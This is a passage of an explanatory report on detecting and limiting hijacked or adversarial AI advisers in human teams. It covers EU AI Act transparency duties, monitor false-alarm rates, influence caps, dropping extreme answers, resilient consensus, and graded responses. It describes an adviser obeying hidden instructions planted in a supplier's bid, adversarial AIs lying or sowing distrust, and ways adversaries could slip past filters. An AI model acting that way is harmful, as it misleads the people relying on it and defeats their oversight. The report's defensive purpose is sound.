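Reasons are more useful when the adviser has to name the file and entry behind each claim, because the pharmacist can then look up the entry. The adviser can still choose which files to cite, so the team should also decide which records every recommendation must address.

### What does European law require?

The European Union has required some of this openness since 2 August 2026, when Article 50 of its AI Act began to apply. An amending regulation that entered into force six days earlier postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems but kept the date for Article 50, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm COBALT. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes one exception, which gives providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August more time to meet the duty to mark generated content.

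The duty that matters most to a team is in Article 50(1). Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI by the time the interaction begins, unless this is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explains how the European Commission reads these rules, but it is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

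Under the guidelines, providers must inform professional users too, and an organisation that builds a chatbot for its own staff becomes a provider. The rule therefore covers the pump team's adviser, because people can ask it questions in the chat. A commercial AI that joined a team's chat as "Kevin" and passed for human would break the rule, but the Act excludes systems that serve only scientific research.

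But the rule covers only two-way exchanges. The guidelines exclude decision-support systems whose users see the output but can't interact with the system. The trivia AI displayed its answers and never chatted, so a commercial product built the same way would probably fall outside Article 50(1), although such an AI can clearly harm a team. The rule also excludes indirect contact. If the finance officer consults an assistant privately, reviews its answer and sends it to the others, Article 50(1) gives them no right to know where it came from.

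The duties to mark content help such a team only a little. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark generated text so that software can detect it, but a colleague reading the message may not notice the mark. Article 50(4) requires a disclosure to readers for some text, but only if it is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, so it doesn't cover an internal recommendation about infusion pumps.

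Under the guidelines, AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making purchases or negotiating contracts, must also disclose the person on whose behalf they act. Courts may reject this interpretation, since the duty in Article 50(1) is to inform people that they are interacting with an AI. Even if courts accept it, agents would not have to disclose their instructions, and the British experiment suggests that the instructions matter more than whom the agent acts for. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point to the EU's rules on political advertising, which don't apply to chatbots, as a better model. Those rules require advertisers to name the sponsor and, if they use personal data to target people, to explain how they chose whom to target.

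None of the four duties in Article 50 requires an AI to give its reasons. The duty in Article 50(1) falls on the provider, who is usually not the outsider who tampers with an adviser. If Supplier B hides an instruction in its bid, the adviser can announce that it is an AI, truthfully state that it acts for the hospital, and still follow the instruction.

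## What do false alarms cost, and can a team limit the damage without being sure?

A hijacked adviser can comply with every disclosure rule, so a team still needs a way to detect one. The detectors tested so far make many mistakes, and the pharmacist, nurse and finance officer would have to decide what to do about an alarm that is probably false. They could also adopt safeguards that don't require them to decide whether the adviser has been hijacked.

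### Most alarms are false when adversaries are rare

The calculations below are illustrations. Some borrow error rates from the trivia experiments, but none of the studies reports them.

Suppose that one AI teammate in 100 is adversarial, and that a detector is right 78 per cent of the time about honest and adversarial teammates alike. Among 10,000 AI teammates, the detector would flag 78 of the 100 adversaries and 2,178 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 78 of its 2,256 alarms, about 3.5 per cent, would be true.

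The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on how many teammates are adversarial, which nobody knows. If one in ten were, 28 per cent of alarms would be true. If one in 100 were, the detector would have to flag fewer than 0.8 per cent of honest teammates, instead of 22 per cent, for half of its alarms to be true.

False alarms also accumulate. Take the fine-tuned monitor of Musaffar and colleagues, with its false positive rate of 17.8 per cent per round and its best threshold of three flags. Suppose that it flags an honest AI at that rate, independently in each round, and that the third flag triggers an accusation. The chance of an accusation within n rounds is:

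1 − [0.822ⁿ + n × 0.178 × 0.822ⁿ⁻¹ + ½n(n − 1) × 0.178² × 0.822ⁿ⁻²]

The monitor would accuse about 26 per cent of honest AIs within 10 rounds and about 85 per cent within 25. The paper's wording could also mean that the accusation comes at the fourth flag, which would make the figures 9 and 67 per cent. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a monitor that misclassifies one AI's habits will probably do so again. Some honest AIs would then be accused almost at once and others never.

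### Setting the threshold

An honest AI collects four or five flags in 25 rounds on average, so a threshold of three is too low for a game of that length. To accuse fewer than 5 per cent of honest AIs, the team would have to wait for nine flags. If the monitor flags every attack, and a real adversary attacks as often as the trivia adversary did, the adversary reaches three flags after about four rounds and nine after about twelve. Waiting for nine flags therefore lets it attack about eight times instead of three.

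No fixed number of flags suits both a 25-round game and an adviser that a hospital consults every day for a year. A team could count only recent flags, or cancel a flag once someone checks the advice and finds it sound.

The right threshold also depends on what the alarm sets off. Removing the AI pays on average if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

where p is the probability that the AI is adversarial, H is the harm it would do if it stayed, and C is the value of the help the team would lose if it were honest. After one alarm from the first detector, p is about 3.5 per cent, so H must be at least 28 times C. Looking up one claim in the regulator's records costs much less than losing the adviser, so the same alarm can justify a check without justifying removal.

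The trivia game shows how much a team can lose by removing an honest AI. The honest AI was right 75 per cent of the time, the adversarial AI 31 per cent and the players 42 per cent. At those rates, a team that doesn't know whether its AI is honest can expect better answers from it than from a player until the chance that it is adversarial reaches 75 per cent (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.31 = 0.42). This calculation understates the danger of keeping the AI, because an adversary can choose to lie about the decisions where a lie does most damage.

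### When distrust is the attacker's aim

An attacker may want the team to distrust its AI. Suppose an honest adviser has found the record of Supplier B's failed alarms. Supplier B would gain if the hospital stopped listening to the adviser, so it could try to plant a hidden instruction that makes the adviser say something absurd about a subject the pharmacist knows well.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust and Reliance*, tested which errors most discourage people from relying on a good AI. They asked 225 people to sort photographs of birds into nine categories with help from an AI that was normally right 96 per cent of the time. People gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one. In five of the first 16 tasks, the researchers altered the image to make the AI misidentify the bird. They did not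 alter the images in the last ten tasks, and the AI got all of those right.

The attacks came on random tasks for some participants and on tasks where people tend to be confident for others. To find the second kind, the researchers had 179 other people identify birds without AI, took agreement among them as a sign of confidence, and trained a model to predict it from the image.

People who had seen the AI fail on the easier tasks agreed with it less often on the last ten tasks (p = 0.031). Their stated trust was also lower, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). It made no significant difference whether the AI's wrong answer was a random category or the one least like the bird in the picture.

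Timing explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI, although Lu and colleagues describe its influence as large. It had no significant effect on how often people switched from their own answer to the AI's, a more direct measure of reliance. Every participant experienced attacks, so the experiment can't show how much five errors reduced reliance compared with none.

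The researchers then designed an attacker that infers how much a person trusts the AI from whether they accept its answers. It looks two tasks ahead to decide whether another attack is worth the penalty for attacking. The researchers tested it only in simulations based partly on the experiment's data, not on real people. It did about as well as constant attacks when the penalty was low, and better than any of the simpler strategies when the penalty was moderate.

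An attacker who wants to mislead a team should lie on hard questions. If the goal is instead to make the team abandon its AI, the attacker should cause errors on easy ones. A rule that automatically removes the AI after a few obvious errors would help an attacker with that second goal.

Lu and colleagues suggest giving the AI extra protection on tasks where people are confident, or placing decoys among those tasks to expose an attacker. The pump team's decoy might be an old purchase with a known outcome. If the adviser assessed it correctly last month but gets it badly wrong today, something has changed, and the hospital can look for the cause before blaming the adviser.

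### Does trust recover?

The harm from a false alarm also depends on how long people stay wary. Lu and colleagues averaged reliance over the last ten tasks, so their comparison doesn't show whether it recovered during them. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan and colleagues found that trust depended mainly on the explanation people were reading at the time, with little carryover between tasks. Repeatedly catching misleading explanations gradually lowered trust, and a run of honest ones restored it. People's overall trust in AI was about the same after the study as before, although a sizeable minority had lost some.

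Research on robots also finds that people's ratings can recover. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), people's trust fell after a robot broke it. By the end of the experiment, the average trust rating was 7.89 among people who had received an explanation from the robot, nearly the level before the fall, and 6.21 among the others. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) reports that ratings of a bathing robot dropped when it first made errors, then almost returned to their starting level while the errors continued. People may have considered those errors minor.

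Letting an AI regain trust helps an honest one that has made a bad impression, but a hostile one can also explain away a mistake or behave well for a while. None of the three studies included a false accusation of sabotage against an honest AI. A team may find a formal accusation harder to put aside than a few errors.

### Capping the AI's influence

A team can limit the damage by capping the influence weight that anyone may give the AI, without having to decide whether it is honest. The cap's effect depends on how the team turns weights into a decision.

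Suppose three people with equal weight vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60 per cent of the time. An honest AI is right 75 per cent of the time, all errors are independent, and an adversarial AI always lies.

| The AI's weight | Team accuracy with the honest AI | Team accuracy with the adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 25% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Between 25% and 50% | 75.6% | 21.6% |
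| Above 50% | 75.0% | 0% |

With less than 25 per cent of the voting weight, the AI has less weight than any one person and can't overturn a majority of the three people. Between 25 and 50 per cent, it decides every split vote but can't overrule the people when they all agree. Above 50 per cent, it decides every vote alone.

Lowering the weight a team gives its AI from the middle range to below 25 per cent raises accuracy by 43 percentage points when the AI is adversarial and reduces it by 11 when the AI is honest. Average accuracy therefore improves only if more than one AI in five is adversarial. If one in 100 is, it falls by about ten points. Limiting the AI's weight makes more sense for a purchase that commits the hospital for ten years than for a weekly order of gloves.

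People's own suspicion acts as an informal limit on the AI's influence. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that it could make teams less susceptible to attack, but it also makes them miss good advice when the AI is honest.

A cap limits how much the AI's answer counts, but the AI can still sway the result by persuading people. If the adviser persuades the nurse to choose Supplier B, her vote counts in full. The cap therefore protects the team best when the team counts the answers people recorded before they saw the AI's.

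The confirmation tree that Berger and colleagues tested on recorded human and AI decisions is close to a cap, because the AI has one vote and can't decide alone. They give a formula for its accuracy. If each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, then

accuracy = ha + h²(1 − a) + (1 − h)ah

If the AI always lies, a is 0 and the accuracy is h². That is 36 per cent for people who are right 60 per cent of the time, and 81 per cent for people who are right 90 per cent. Both groups would do better without the AI, but the second group loses much less accuracy by working with it.

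The tie-breaker's skill also mattered in Berger and colleagues' data. For the least accurate third of decision-makers, the tree raised accuracy by 17 points compared with giving them the AI's advice when someone from the most accurate third broke ties, but lowered it by about one point when the tie-breaker came from the least accurate third. Those AIs' mistakes were not deliberate, but the result suggests that the pump team should save its most knowledgeable member for disagreements with the adviser.

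### Dropping extreme answers

When the answers are numbers, a team can leave out the extremes before averaging. Suppose the three people expect 6, 8 and 10 failed alarms a year from Supplier B's pumps, and the adviser claims there will be none. The plain average of the four answers is 6. If the team drops the highest and the lowest and averages the other two, it gets 7, which is closer to the people's own average of 8. With four answers, this is also the median. It stays between 7 and 9 whatever number the adviser gives, while a claim of 100 would raise the plain average to 31.

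This protection can also make the team's estimate less accurate. If the true figure is 20 and an honest adviser reports it from the regulator's records, dropping the extremes gives the team 9, while the plain average would have given 11.

A modest lie can still change a close decision. If the hospital rejects any pump with eight or more expected failures, the three people would reject Supplier B's pump. The adviser can get it accepted by answering 6, which brings the result down to 7. Nobody would find that answer suspicious, because one of the people gave it too.

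If everyone's answers go on one shared sheet, the median stays within the range of the honest answers as long as most members are honest. The problem is harder when members exchange answers separately, because the adviser can then tell the nurse one thing and the pharmacist another. The theory of resilient consensus covers such cases and deals with when honest members can reach agreement even though others misbehave.

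Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, restate a classic result for groups in which everyone can communicate with everyone else. A procedure that guarantees exact agreement among N members, of whom B misbehave, exists if and only if

N ≥ 3B + 1

A group with one hostile member needs at least four members, which is the size of the pump team. In a group of three, the pharmacist might hear one answer from the adviser and a different version of it from the nurse, and be unable to tell which of them is lying.

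The result shows only that a suitable procedure exists. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012), in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*, describe a simple rule for larger networks. Each member repeatedly drops the F highest and F lowest answers from its contacts and averages the rest with its own. The rule doesn't require anyone to identify the misbehaving members (*r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs*, 2017).

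The rule succeeds if no honest member has more than F misbehaving contacts and the network is "(2F + 1)-robust". A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups within it, at least one group contains someone with r or more contacts outside that group. According to *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025), a fully connected team of n members is r-robust for r up to half of n, rounded up. One hostile member (F = 1) requires r = 3, so a fully connected team needs at least five members to meet the condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a team of four may still reach agreement.

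*A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) states that the honest members are guaranteed to end up with the same value, within the range of their starting values. If those starting values are all too high or all too low, the members will agree on a wrong answer.

The rule can also fail without an adversary. Zhang and colleagues imagine two groups whose members all talk to each other but each have only one contact in the other group. If each group starts with its own shared value, and the two values differ, everyone discards the outsider's value as extreme and the groups never agree. A hospital's clinicians and finance staff could fail to agree in the same way.

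When a network isn't robust enough for this rule, members can keep some weight on their own first answer throughout. *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) found that this always limits the error, though honest members no longer settle on their exact average. This method did better than dropping extremes in a simulated network where each member had three contacts and two members were malicious. For people, it would mean recording an answer before seeing the AI's, then moving only part of the way from it.

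### What tests with teams of AIs add

Tests on language models offer a comparison, though people may respond differently. Anand and Pappas asked 15 honest AI agents to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50 while other agents tried to prevent agreement. The honest agents often failed, even when agreement was theoretically possible. When software removed the extreme proposals before the agents saw them, they agreed almost every time. When the software was set for six adversaries but there were only four, two or none, the honest agents still agreed in all ten trials of each setting. But the adversaries pushed towards the ends of the range and didn't know that proposals were being filtered. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that adversaries could evade the filter with proposals within the range of the honest agents' own.

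Other studies differ on how fragile such groups are. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), a single malicious agent was enough to make agreement collapse. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups of seven could often cope with six malicious members on school mathematics problems. That result is consistent with the theory, which implies only that some adversary can defeat a group beyond the limit. A correct solution to a mathematics problem may also persuade other agents even when the majority disagrees, whereas a preference for one supplier can't be proved correct in the same way.

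How a group weighs its members' answers may matter more than how many adversaries it has. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, put one adversary that always claimed full confidence into groups of seven AI agents. In fully connected groups that weighted answers by stated confidence, the stronger honest agents' accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 81 to 50 per cent. It fell only to 78 per cent when each agent scored the others' answers itself and dropped the worst. People should likewise be wary of trusting an adviser more because it sounds certain.

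### Vetoes and graded responses

Each person could have a veto over steps that the team can't undo. The adviser may rank the bids, but the hospital signs only if all three people agree. However, a veto helps only if somebody uses it. In the drone experiment, fewer than half of the teams overcame the attack, even though one report was enough to end the hijacked mission.

Vetoes produce false alarms too. Suppose three people can each veto a purchase, and each independently stops 40 per cent of bad purchases and 10 per cent of good ones. Together, they stop 78 per cent of the bad purchases and 27 per cent of the good ones. An adversary that wants only to delay the hospital could exploit this by raising doubts about every bid. The team may lose less by making the step reversible, for example by trying ten pumps on one ward before ordering the rest.

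A team can also match its response to the strength of the evidence. Musaffar and colleagues propose that a monitor's flags could prompt people to intervene or trigger a closer audit. With the detector from the first calculation, each alarm multiplies the odds that the AI is adversarial by 0.78 ÷ 0.22, or about 3.5. The responses in this table are suggestions that no experiment has tested as a set.

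| Independent alarms | Chance that the AI is adversarial | Possible response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | Record first answers and keep a log |
| 1 | 3.5% | Check the claims behind the recommendation |
| 2 | 11% | Cap the AI's weight and consult an independent second AI |
| 3 | 31% | Keep the AI out of irreversible decisions and audit its instructions and memory |
| 4 | 61% | Remove the AI and review its earlier advice |

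The percentages hold only if the alarms are independent. Four flags from one monitor that misreads the adviser's style are little better evidence than one flag. Flags from a monitor, a second AI and a check against the regulator's records are better evidence, as long as the three don't rely on the same files. If a single mistake could do great harm, the team should take the stronger measures earlier.

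*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes a related approach for robots in dangerous settings. Software would measure signs of how much people trust the robot during a mission, adjust its behaviour, and vary its autonomy so that people stay responsible for value judgements. The proposal addresses mistakes and conflicting priorities, not hijacking. A hijacked robot with access to those measurements could learn how much misbehaviour people will tolerate, so the software should run where the robot can't read or change it.

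Graded responses also limit what an attacker can gain by trying to get the adviser dismissed. If the team responds to one absurd answer only by checking the regulator's records, Supplier B has delayed them by a few minutes, and the adviser can still report the failed alarms.
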